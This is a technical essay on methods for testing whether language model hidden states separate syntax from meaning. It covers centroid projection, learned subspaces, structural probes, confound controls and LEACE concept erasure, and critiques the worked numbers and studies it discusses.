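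The shares add up properly only if the two centroids are at right angles. Suppose the semantic centroid is (1, 0, 0), the syntactic one is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the sentence is (2, 1, 2), with a squared length of 9. Each centroid alone accounts for 4/9 of this, or 44 per cent. Adding the two gives 89 per cent, which is too much because it counts their overlap twice. To avoid this, we can remove from one centroid its projection onto the other before computing the shares:

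| Order | Semantic share | Syntactic share | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the semantic part from the syntactic centroid | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Remove the syntactic part from the semantic centroid | 11% | 44% | 44% |

The residual is the same in both cases, but the order determines which centroid the overlap is attributed to. In this example, changing the order reverses the conclusion about which is more important.

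For DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues removed the semantic part from the syntactic centroids, which counts any overlap as meaning. The order of removal probably matters little there, because the two centroids have an average cosine of only 0.1. If their separate shares were 25 per cent for meaning and 10 per cent for syntax, this order would reduce syntax to about 7 per cent, and the opposite order would reduce meaning to about 22 per cent.

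The syntactic centroid accounts for more of the sentence vector's squared length in the first layers, and the semantic centroid accounts for more in the central layers. Concatenating tokens increases the syntactic share and averaging them increases the semantic share, which agrees with the similarity results. Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length in the central layers.

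The semantic share may be too low, especially in the early layers. The researchers subtracted the mean of the English sentences from the translations' centroids too. If translations lie in a different region from English, all the semantic centroids keep a common offset unrelated to any particular sentence. An offset as long as the sentence-specific part and at right angles to everything else would halve the share.

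The other 60 per cent or more may also contain syntax and meaning. Acevedo and colleagues think their linear method probably captures only part of both, and that sentence vectors probably also contain much information that isn't strictly linguistic. A share of squared length also doesn't measure a share of information, because a classifier can use a direction even if the vectors have only a small component along it.

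### Which comes first in training?

Pythia-6.9b is an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, released with checkpoints (copies saved during training) from step 0 to step 143,000. Acevedo and colleagues computed the shares at different checkpoints, taking the layer with the largest share each time. The syntactic share reached about half of the squared length very early in training. The semantic share built up later, mainly in the central layers. At step 512, the syntactic share was extremely large and varied across layers differently than in the finished model. The researchers do not explain this spike.

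Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 comes after roughly 1.1 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the total. Other studies also find that much changes around this time. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) estimates how many directions neighbouring vectors spread over in the same model. This number changes most between steps 512 and 8,000. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues tested whether Pythia models prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". This preference began to develop by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The vectors of the tested words began to approach their final directions only well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion.

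Behaviour follows the same order. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested Pythia-12b on phrases such as "let alone". The model learned early where "let alone" can appear in a sentence, but it learned much later that "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. Scivetti and colleagues caution that they used different kinds of tests for form and meaning, so the delay doesn't prove that models learn the two separately.

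The semantic centroids come from translations, but Pythia's training corpus was essentially English. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that it contained enough foreign text to give a signal. The late rise in the semantic share may therefore show when the model learned some Spanish and German rather than when it learned what English sentences mean.

Much of the early syntactic share may not reflect grammar either. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that the smaller Pythia-1B relies on detectors for specific tokens after 1 billion tokens of training, and favours more abstract features by 4 billion. Sentences with the same template often have "the" in the same place, so detecting that one word could produce a large syntactic share. The researchers who computed the centroids also reversed the order of orthogonalisation for Pythia, removing the syntactic part from the semantic centroids, so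 anything the two had in common early in training counted as syntax.

The model may still be learning syntax after the early peak in the syntactic share. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), the distance between the vectors of a sentence and a syntactically altered version grows steadily throughout training in Pythia-410M. This growth isn't conclusive evidence of further learning, since longer vectors alone can increase a plain distance.

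### Learning subspaces instead of averaging

The evidence for separation is much weaker for single units, the individual entries of a hidden state. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found the 1 per cent of units in seven models that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. The sets for different types of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun, overlapped by 15 to 23 per cent, whereas two random sets would overlap by 1 per cent. They also overlapped by 13 per cent with the units that responded to swapping a noun or verb without breaking the grammar. Kryvosheieva et al. conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, but 13 per cent is close to 15 per cent, and agreement shares fewer units with other syntactic phenomena (6 to 8 per cent) than with these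 changes of meaning.

Even if every unit responds to both syntax and meaning, the two may still lie along separate directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in three small language models. They trained a linear map that turns a sentence vector into a new vector with a syntactic block, a semantic block and a residual block. They used 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that has the same structure. Training brought each sentence close to its paraphrase in the semantic block and close to its structural match in the syntactic block.

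They then tested the map on 627 sentences from another dataset. To test meaning, they looked for a sentence's paraphrase among 70 distractors with the sentence's structure but different words. To test syntax, they looked for one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases. The selectivity of a block is its advantage over the other block, as a fraction of its own accuracy:

selectivity = (accuracy of the right block − accuracy of the wrong block) / accuracy of the right block

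| Map allowed | Pythia-160M: syntax | meaning | Pythia-410M: syntax | meaning | GPT-2 XL: syntax | meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Any invertible linear map | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Sorting the units into two groups barely separates syntax from meaning, but a rotation is enough to separate them quite well. These scores are ratios, so they give little information about absolute accuracy. A score of 0.94 could come from accuracies of 0.80 and 0.05, or 0.16 and 0.01.

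With invertible maps, the semantic block finds sentences with the same structure at only 2 to 6 per cent of the syntactic block's rate, but the syntactic block finds paraphrases at 20 to 34 per cent of the semantic block's rate. Some meaning therefore remains in the syntactic block, which fits the finding that removing syntactic centroids makes paraphrases less similar. That remaining meaning may be only shared vocabulary, since the paraphrases often have the same word in the same position and the sentences with matching structure rarely do.

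A learned subspace can include many directions rather than the single one a centroid gives. A learned map can also separate directions that aren't at right angles. For example, if meaning lies along (1, 0) and syntax along (0.6, 0.8), a sentence with one unit of meaning and two of syntax has the vector (2.2, 1.6). Projecting out the syntax direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8, so the projection has also removed a fifth of the meaning. A suitable invertible map turns the same vector into the coordinates (1, 2), where setting the second coordinate to zero removes the syntax and leaves the meaning unchanged.

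In another of Saha and colleagues' experiments, the effect of removing directions depended heavily on how many were removed. Small recurrent networks were trained to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A single direction explained 77 per cent of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, but removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. Removing a learned subspace for motion lowered accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent, close to guessing, but accuracy on colour only from 87 to 84 per cent. So if removing a single centroid has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model encodes two properties independently.

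A learned map has so many adjustable entries, over a million for the 1,024-number vectors in Pythia-410M, that it might create a separation the model itself doesn't have. Testing on new sentences makes this less likely. In a vision model, Saha and her co-authors also trained maps on shuffled labels, and the separation disappeared. They didn't run this control on the language models, and they tested the language subspaces only by retrieval, without removing them from a working model. An average has no adjustable entries, so flexible fitting can't explain why removing averages separates syntax from meaning in the probe results for DeepSeek-V3.

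## What else could a centroid carry, and which controls can exclude it?

Sentences with the same POS template also have the same length and often the same function words in the same places, and a language model may have written them all in one go. Averaging keeps everything they share, so a template's centroid may contain these properties as well as the syntax, or instead of it.

Acevedo and colleagues use three controls in the DeepSeek-V3 study, and each excludes a different alternative:

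| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | similarity between any two sets of English sentences | every property that paired sentences share |
| Held-out centroid | the fall in similarity from subtracting sentences from themselves | every property that the held-out sentences share with the rest of their group |
| Randomly chosen wrong centroid | whatever all centroids have in common | every property that differs between groups |

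### Why a random wrong centroid isn't enough

Suppose DeepSeek-V3's sentence vectors contained only length: (2, 0) for every seven-word sentence and (0, 2) for every nine-word one. The traveler sentence has seven words, so removing its own template's centroid leaves (0, 0), while removing the centroid of a nine-word template changes nothing. This is the result we would hope for, yet these vectors contain no syntax. The control of removing another template's centroid therefore shows that a centroid is specific to its group, but not which of the group's properties makes it so.

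A wrong template of the same length would be a more informative control. Suppose the first number in each vector represents a length of seven words, and the other two represent the structures of two seven-word templates. The traveler sentence is (2, 1, 0) and the other template's centroid is (2, 0, 1). Removing that centroid from the sentence leaves (0.4, 1, −0.8), which keeps the structural part that removing the sentence's own centroid would have eliminated. If the vectors contained only length, removing either centroid would leave nothing.

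Acevedo and his co-authors picked the wrong template at random. Their 96 templates have 6 to 10 words, so if the five lengths were about equally common, the wrong template would be as long as the right one only about a fifth of the time.

### Length and function words

Taking the last six tokens of every sentence equalises the number of hidden states but not their positions. If each word is one token, these are tokens 2 to 7 in a seven-word sentence and tokens 5 to 10 in a ten-word sentence. Hidden states partly reflect position, because the model needs it to process word order, and sentences with the same template all contribute the same positions to their centroid.

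Function words enter in a similar way, because tags such as "determiner" and "modal verb" cover only a few words each. The low word overlap between sentences and their twins, about 10 per cent, seems to deal with this, but it describes single pairs and the centroid is an average over the whole template. The study's own example shows the difference. "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same template as these four sentences:

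- We can barely see the stars
- You could neatly arrange the items
- We should fairly distribute the tasks
- She will kindly assist the newcomers

All five sentences have "the" as their fifth word, so their average will contain the typical hidden state of "the" at that position, whatever else the model encodes about the structure.

To exclude both length and function words, the wrong template must have the same length and the same function words in the same places. For example, "The old farmer slept in a barn" and "The farmer slept soundly in a barn" both have seven words, with "the", "in" and "a" in the same positions, but the second to fourth words are adjective, noun and verb in the first sentence and noun, verb and adverb in the second. If the second template's centroid removed as much similarity as the first template's own, the effect would have little to do with the structural difference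 between them.

### Word order or syntax?

Even this comparison can't separate syntax from word order. A POS template is a list of word classes in a fixed order, so a vector that encoded only that a sentence ends with a preposition, a determiner and a noun, in that order, could identify many templates without grouping any words into phrases. By definition, every wrong template differs from the right one in order as well as structure.

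Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is a serious alternative. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden state at a sentence's final full stop in seven language models. They first trained a decoder to reconstruct the whole sentence from that one vector. They then tried to replace the vector with one computed from a simple formula, which uses a vector f for each word and a vector r for each role in the sentence. For each word, the formula multiplies every entry of f by every entry of its role's r, which gives a table of numbers. It then adds up the tables for all the words and applies one linear map to the total.

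The formula works only with a suitable definition of a role, so McCoy and colleagues compared several. A sequential role is a word's position counted from both ends, such as second from the left and fourth from the right. A syntactic role is the chain of grammatical relations that links a word to the root of the sentence. They tested both on sentences with varied structures, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". The decoder reproduced the sentences consistently well from vectors computed with sequential roles, and much worse from those computed with syntactic roles. They conclude that these hidden states mainly capture linear order.

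Their test may favour order somewhat, because the decoder gets credit only for reproducing a sentence word for word. But they report further analyses that support the same conclusion, and the result is consistent with Acevedo and colleagues' finding that syntactic similarity drops when they average over tokens, which discards positions. A sequential role also implies the sentence's length, since a word that is second from the left and fourth from the right must be in a five-word sentence. If template centroids contain sequential roles, they therefore contain length too.

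McCoy and colleagues didn't compare sequential with syntactic roles for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". The subject in these sentences is always second from the left and fourth from the right, so both kinds of role carry the same information. They can't be distinguished in any part-of-speech (POS) template with a single structure.

The other study concerns structural probes, an older way to look for syntax. Each is a linear map trained so that the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between the words in a syntactic tree. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a probe recovers each of 42 grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In BERT, an older model, three properties of a relation explained 74 per cent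 of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.736): the average distance between the two words on a log scale, the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the head words (the words that the others depend on).

The probe recovered relations less often when the words were further apart. If the regression uses natural logarithms, doubling the typical distance goes with a fall of about 17 percentage points in the recovery rate. The probe did best on relations with fairly fixed wording, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that the model may learn these relations by something like detecting short word sequences. The same three properties mattered in four other models, including GPT-J with 6 billion parameters.

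The probe may still be finding syntax, since people also find long-distance relations harder to process. But a probe can recover many short links just by connecting neighbouring words. Most links are short in sentences of 6 to 10 words, so it is hard to tell from the DeepSeek-V3 dataset whether a probe is detecting syntax or only proximity.

### Ambiguous templates and split words

The centroid of an ambiguous template averages two structures, which probably makes it a worse match for both. Acevedo and colleagues treat this as a minor problem that manual checks mostly rule out, but the same ambiguity would make a very good control. "She opened the door with a key" and "She liked the house with a garden" have the same length, part-of-speech tags and function words, in the same order, but differ in what the final phrase modifies.

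Researchers could build one centroid from each kind of sentence, then remove each centroid from held-out sentences of both kinds. If removing the matching centroid had the larger effect, the cause would have to be something other than sentence length, word order or function words. The two kinds would still need similar verbs and nouns, because "opened" makes an instrument more likely than "liked" does.

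Tokenisation is easier to handle. A template with adverbs may contain more long words that the tokenizer splits, so that the last six tokens cover only four or five words. The centroid can then include how the template's words tend to split, and comparing it with a random wrong centroid doesn't exclude this. Acevedo and colleagues fix the number of tokens but report no restriction on split words. In their study of GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues used only words that the model treats as single tokens. Vigneaux and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word's tokens to get one vector per word. Either method would work for POS templates.

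### Meaning that passes for syntax

A centroid can also carry the meanings that its template favours. Work on structural probes shows that such an effect can be large. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced words with invented ones that kept the original English endings, so that "enjoyed" became "povicated". The tree structure stayed the same, but every probe trained on a language model did worse. For one type of probe, the share of links recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models.

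The models had never seen the invented words, which could explain part of the drop. Chervenak, in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, therefore used real words in nonsensical combinations, changing sentences like "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" to ones like "The desk considered the sincerest airplane". On 500 such sentences, the share of links that a BERT probe recovered fell from 0.764 to 0.524. Some of the lost links seem purely grammatical, such as those between a determiner and its noun, so it isn't clear that the probe lost only semantic cues. It may also work less well on unusual text in general.

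Researchers could run the same test on a template's centroid by building it from nonsense sentences with the right tags, then removing it from sensible ones. Any fall in similarity couldn't come from a meaning common to sensible sentences that fit the template, because the nonsense sentences would lack it. The random word replacement used in 2021 was close to this, whereas Acevedo and colleagues asked for sentences that make sense.

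### Who wrote the sentences?

Gemini wrote all the original sentences, listing them template by template. A language model that writes a long list in one go is likely to repeat themes and phrasings. Any that recur in every template are in every centroid, so the wrong-centroid control excludes them, but it can't exclude those that vary from one template to the next.

The syntax twins give some protection, because the centroid removed from an original sentence is computed only from twins, and ChatGPT wrote most of the twins. But the two models wrote them in batches of 100 or 200. If the batches followed the order of the templates, most twins in a template came from the same model and batch. Centroids of human-written sentences with the same tags would avoid this problem, because people writing independently wouldn't share Gemini's habits for a particular template.

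### Confounds in the semantic centroids

The semantic centroids are safer from some confounds. Acevedo and colleagues told Gemini to avoid proper nouns, so the translations can't have in common names that stay the same in every language. The wrong semantic centroid, used as a control, also comes from much the same translators as the right one, so the control excludes any translator's general style. That includes the style of DeepSeek 3.1, a later version of the model under study, which wrote the Chinese translations.

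Related words in different languages are harder to exclude. "Invention" is "invención" in Spanish and "invenzione" in Italian, and the model may give such words similar vectors because of their spelling as well as their meaning. A centroid from the Chinese and Arabic translations alone would mostly avoid this, since neither language uses the Latin alphabet. The researchers varied which languages went into the centroid, but they report only averages over those selections, which can't show whether the alphabet matters.

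Leftover word overlap can't affect the centroid, which contains no English, but it can affect the similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase, which may be similar mainly because both contain "rules". The right centroid contains the meaning of "reglas" and "Regeln", so removing it could lower the similarity by removing the meaning of that one word. Removing the wrong centroid, which comes from translations about something else, would leave that meaning in place. Researchers could exclude this explanation by repeating the removal on paraphrases that share no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the original.

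That would still not show whether the centroid represents the sentence's meaning or just a collection of word meanings. Translations of "The nurse thanked the teacher" and "The teacher thanked the nurse" contain the same words, so using the second sentence's centroid as the wrong centroid for the first is a strict test. If it removed as much similarity as the right one, the centroid would carry the topic and the participants, but not who thanked whom.

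Translations can also preserve structure. The Spanish and Italian translations of the sentence about rules, for example, follow the English fairly closely. A good control would be the translations of another sentence with the same template, because their centroid would contain much the same structure and a similar length, but a different meaning.

### When length alone predicts the target

Length deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many properties of a sentence depend on it. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) trained linear probes on sentence vectors from three embedding models to predict how many propositions, or distinct units of meaning, human annotators would find in a Wikipedia sentence. On 539 test sentences, the number of tokens alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the human counts. The probes' predictions had correlations of 0.77 to 0.83, and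 only one of the three probes did better than the token count, so these correlations alone are weak evidence that the vectors encode the number of propositions.

Li and colleagues used two controls to test what the probes added beyond token count. First, they adjusted both the probes' outputs and the human counts to remove whatever token count could predict, then correlated what was left. The probes' correlations fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, and token count's was about zero. Second, they took 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts. The probes picked the sentence with more propositions 67 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the vectors contain some information about propositions beyond length, though much less than the raw correlations suggest.

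The exact-length pairs correspond to wrong templates of equal length. They are the more reliable of the two controls, because adjusting a correlation for length works only if the adjustment models the effect of length correctly.

Li and colleagues also describe a pilot study that they retracted. It had 48 sentences, and they computed the whitening, which gives all directions equal variance, from the same sentences they tested on. With far fewer sentences than dimensions, the regression could in effect memorise the answers it was supposed to predict. In the pilot, a modern embedding model scored much higher than one from 2021, with length-adjusted correlations of 0.58 and 0.14. In the full study, the older model scored slightly higher than the best modern one. The same mistake is possible in centroid studies. Six concatenated hidden states from DeepSeek-V3 have 43,008 entries, about 20 times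 the number of sentences, so whitening computed from the test sentences could easily produce plausible but meaningless results.

### A fuller set of controls

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) has the most thorough set of controls so far. Li and Kim subtracted the centroid of ungrammatical sentences from the centroid of grammatical ones and used the resulting difference-in-means vector as a mass-mean probe. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, always on the final hidden layer.

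Li and Kim run many of their tests on BLiMP, a collection of 67 English datasets. Each dataset targets one type of error and contains pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". In the first experiment, they computed the vector from other sentences, taken from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested it on all 67 datasets. The probe succeeded on 13 per cent of the datasets in the weakest model and 94 per cent in the strongest.

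**Shuffled labels.** Li and Kim also fitted probes after randomly reassigning the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". They counted the real probe as successful only if it beat these by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. This excludes separation by chance, which is a real risk with thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't exclude confounds. If ungrammatical sentences were always longer, shuffling would break the labels' link with both length and grammar, so a probe that measured only length would pass.

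**Centring by token.** Before fitting a probe, the researchers subtracted each token's average hidden state from every hidden state of that token. The average is then zero for both "like" and "likes", so the probe can't succeed just because one word is more common in ungrammatical sentences. For template centroids, this would remove much of what "the" contributes in a fixed position.

The correction can also remove too much. If "likes" occurred only in ungrammatical sentences, subtracting its average would remove the effect of the error as well. It can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the token at that position, while the hidden state also contains information about earlier words.

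In 40 of the datasets, annotations mark the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Li and Kim fitted probes at that word, at the final punctuation mark, and at the token just before the error. All 25 models had successful probes at the error and at the final punctuation mark, but not at the token before the error. This suggests that the probes respond to the error itself rather than to a difference in how the sentences begin.

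For many pairs, though, this result was certain in advance. Both example sentences start with "These dogs", and a decoder-only model computes identical hidden states for identical beginnings, so no probe could tell the two sentences apart from those states. The control is informative only for pairs that differ earlier in the sentence.

If a probe relied on a quirk of one dataset, it should fail on others. Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of the 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. Leaving out tests on the type of error the probe was fitted on lowered the success rate at the final punctuation mark by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was 6.6 per cent higher when the probe was fitted and tested on the same type of error, so the vectors also contain something specific to each type.

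In the five strongest models, the researchers also tested English probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. Success fell only slightly in the Llama models but sharply in two others. Where the probes transfer, English function words can't fully explain their success.

**Regression on surface similarity.** A probe could still transfer between two datasets because they contain similar sentences. The researchers checked whether a probe's accuracy on a new dataset depended on how similar the two datasets were in sentence length, vocabulary and average hidden states. It did, but the effects were small, and accuracy after adjusting for them was still well above that of the shuffled-label probes.

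The same analysis would also work for the wrong-centroid control. With 96 templates, there are 9,120 ways to remove one template's centroid from another's sentences. Researchers could measure how much damage each wrong centroid does and test whether the damage depends on the two templates having equal length, shared function words or similar endings. That would show which properties the centroids contain, and it might explain the strong effect in the middle layers.

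Language models usually assign lower probabilities to ungrammatical sentences, so a probe that appears to detect grammar could be measuring probability instead. To test this, Li and Kim took their grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of sentences and their ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe based on probability should then fail on ordinary sentences or give reversed answers.

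The largest fall in accuracy in any model was 3.19 percentage points, and in some models accuracy rose. This is strong evidence against probability as the main explanation, but the fall isn't negligible. In the five strongest models, accuracy on English averages only about 67 per cent, so 3 points is nearly a fifth of the margin over guessing.

### A vector that is partly mixed

The probes also responded to some properties other than grammar. Li and Kim tested them on 26 datasets whose sentences differ in qualities such as plausibility, truth and how easy they are to picture. Averaged over models, grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2 per cent of these tests, compared with 55.9 per cent of the tests on grammatical datasets. Probes fitted on the other properties succeeded on 11.5 per cent of the grammar tests. Success across properties was limited to a few of the datasets, but it was more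 common than the success criterion should allow by chance.

So the difference between the two centroids mostly reflects grammar and partly something else, perhaps a sentence's general oddness. To find out how much the probes depend on the non-grammatical part, Li and Kim applied projection removal to the vector itself.

They took each grammaticality vector and removed its projection onto the average of the 26 vectors for other properties, and separately onto the single one most similar to it. The probes worked about as well after either removal. When they instead removed the projection onto the average of 26 other grammaticality vectors, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so the method can break a probe when it removes the information the probe uses.

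This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on the other properties, although each test removes only one direction. As further evidence, probes fitted on plausible sentences lost only about one percentage point of accuracy when both the grammatical and the ungrammatical test sentences made no sense. Those test sentences are much closer to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas" than anything in the DeepSeek-V3 data.

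Another difference is that Li and Kim study grammaticality, not the structure of a template. A vector can mark a sentence as ungrammatical without representing how its words combine, and Li and Kim say that the link between their vectors and syntactic representations has not yet been established. It is easier to apply their controls to syntactic centroids than to apply their conclusion.

### Adjusting for several labels at once

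Projection removal takes a confound out of a vector that already contains it. One can instead estimate the effects of several properties together, so that the confound never enters the vector. Suppose a model adds (2, 0) to the vector of every long sentence and (0, 1) to the vector of every passive sentence. A dataset has equal numbers of active and passive sentences, but four fifths of the passive sentences are long and only one fifth of the active ones are. The passive centroid is then (1.6, 1) and the active centroid is (0.4, 0). Their difference is (1.2, 1), which reflects length more than the passive.

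A joint regression fits a vector for every label at once, so that the sum of the vectors for a sentence's labels predicts its sentence vector as closely as possible. In effect, it compares passive with active sentences of the same length. Here it gives (0, 1) for the passive, which has no length component.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, use this approach for embeddings of images and their captions, with 256 labels such as "red" and "round". Their estimate is

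B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

where Z contains the n embeddings and Y their labels, both with the mean subtracted, I is the identity matrix, and each row of B is the vector for one label. The number α is a penalty that keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated. The penalty has a cost. With α = 0.1, the vector for the passive in our example becomes (0.30, 0.65), so some of the length comes back, though much less than in the difference between centroids.

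In their data, using joint regression instead of differences between group means lowered the typical overlap between the vectors for different labels from 0.171 to 0.111, where 0 means the vectors are all at right angles. So some of the overlap came from labels that tend to occur together. The rest may reflect how the model arranges these concepts, in which case statistical adjustment should not remove it.

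If each POS template has its own label, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the template, because every sentence with a given template has the same number of words. The labels would have to describe features that occur in templates of different lengths, such as a passive verb, a final prepositional phrase or "the" as the second-last word. Like the centroid method, the regression also assumes that the effects are additive.

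The regression adjusts only for labelled properties, as Zhou and Gerych acknowledge. Acevedo and colleagues could label every sentence for length, function words and the model that wrote it. But if Gemini often used the same theme in one template and nobody labelled it, that theme would remain in the vectors for that template's features.

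## Is the information gone once the centroid is removed?

When Acevedo and colleagues removed each sentence's syntactic centroid, the accuracy of their template classifier fell to 0.10 in DeepSeek-V3 and to 0.01, about the level of random guessing, in the two smaller models. A result like this could support three claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| This classifier fails | training it on intact vectors and testing it on altered ones |
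| Every linear classifier fails | showing that the altered vectors have the same average for every template |
| No classifier succeeds | showing that the altered vectors are statistically independent of the template |

The template result supports only the first claim, because the researchers trained the classifier on intact vectors.

### Why retraining matters

If we halve the first number in every sentence vector, a classifier that relied on this number may fail, but a new one can double its weight on that number. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested a filter that similarly shrinks hidden states along some directions without setting any to zero. They trained new linear probes to detect seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in three language models. Average accuracy was 0.893 both before and after filtering.

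Projection removal sets each sentence vector's component along one direction to zero, so reweighting can't restore it. But that direction differs between templates. The 96 centroids can span up to 95 dimensions around their mean, and each sentence loses only one of these and keeps whatever it has along the others.

The hidden states may still contain a lot of information about the template even when accuracy is 0.01. Removing the centroid lowers the classifier's score for the correct template in particular, so a similar template may now score highest. If the classifier always mistook each template for a different wrong one, its accuracy would be zero, but its mistakes would identify the correct template perfectly. The researchers could check this by counting which wrong templates the classifier chooses for each correct one.

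### When the removal reveals the template

Researchers need to know a sentence's template to choose which centroid to remove. This choice can leave a trace in the altered vector.

Imagine two templates whose sentences have the same four vectors: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose sampling error makes the estimated centroids point along (1, 0) for template A and (0, 1) for template B. Projecting out each template's centroid direction turns the A sentences into (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the B sentences into (1, 0) and (−1, 0). We can now identify a sentence's template by checking which coordinate is zero, although the original vectors contained no information about the template.

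The same thing happens with 96 templates. After the removal, a sentence vector is at right angles to its own template's centroid, and normally to no other. Anyone with a list of the centroids could identify the template by finding the centroid whose dot product with the vector is zero, within rounding error. This would work even if we had assigned the sentences to templates at random.

*Oracle LEACE*, a post from the AI research organisation EleutherAI, describes a related method that uses each vector's label to shift the classes until their averages coincide. No linear classifier can then do better than chance, but the post warns that in preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on the shifted data often identified the label better than networks trained on the original data.

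Retraining the template classifier wouldn't fully solve the problem either. With exact centroids, projection removal leaves every template with an average of zero, so a new linear classifier should fail. But each centroid is estimated from a few sentences, and the originals' centroid is removed from the twins and the twins' centroid from the originals. Suppose the twins in one template average (2, 0.2) and the originals (2, −0.2), where the second number is sampling error. After the removal, the averages are (0.04, 0.40) and (0.04, −0.40). A classifier trained on the altered twins would learn to associate the template with a positive second number, but in the originals that number is negative on average. Sampling error, rather than anything about syntax, could therefore push its accuracy below chance.

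Removing the same centroid from both sets has the opposite problem. If a third group of sentences gives a centroid of (2, 0.5), removing it leaves (0.07, −0.28) and (0.16, −0.66). Both second numbers are now negative because both sets lost the same sampling error, and this shared sign makes the template easier to identify. A fair test has to treat every sentence alike during removal, whatever its template.

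### When does every linear classifier fail?

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. "Better" means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression. This failure of linear prediction is called linear guardedness.

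A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector, so classes with equal averages also have equal average scores. With a convex loss, variation around an average score cannot lower the expected loss, so the classifier would do at least as well by giving every sentence that average score. Conversely, if two class averages differ, a classifier can reduce its loss by making its scores depend slightly on the difference.

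A classifier can be more accurate without having a lower loss. Suppose class A has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and class B has −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both classes average zero, but guessing A for every positive value and B for every negative one is right three quarters of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because the rule's large errors would raise the loss more than its correct answers would lower it.

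The method that Belrose and colleagues propose, also called LEACE, makes the class averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two classes, let δ be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. The method replaces each vector x with

x − a(x) δ, where a(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

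LEACE uses labels to estimate δ, μ and Σ, then applies the same formula to every vector. Each new vector depends only on the old one, so LEACE can't add information about the label the way a removal chosen by label can.

In the earlier example for difference-in-means vectors, the true statements had the vectors (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the false ones had (1, 1) and (1, 3). LEACE changes the true statements' vectors to (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), and the false statements' vectors to the same two. We could also make the averages equal by projection, setting the first number to its overall mean of 2 in all four vectors. This changes the vectors slightly more, by a total squared distance of 6 compared with 5 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the data have a mean of zero and the entries are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

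With more classes, LEACE has to remove more directions, up to one fewer than the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech. For 96 templates, LEACE would remove the same directions, up to 95 of them, from every sentence vector. That is a small part of the 21,504 dimensions in three concatenated hidden states from DeepSeek-V3, and removing 95 random dimensions would be an easy control.

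The method is less suitable for meaning. If each sentence's meaning is its own class, making 2,000 class averages equal could require removing 1,999 dimensions, and those may be all the dimensions along which the sentences differ.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit LEACE. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted it on 120 examples at a time, removing one direction. On held-out data, new probes had an accuracy of 0.663, well below the 0.893 after removing a random direction but still above chance (0.5), so some of the information remained.

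*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much difference between the class averages remains on new data after erasure. The squared length of this remaining difference, measured relative to the data's normal variation, grows roughly with the number of entries in each vector divided by the number of examples. In the template dataset, each vector has ten times as many entries as there are sentences, so the remaining difference could be large. To reduce it, researchers would need many more sentences or would have to compress the vectors first.

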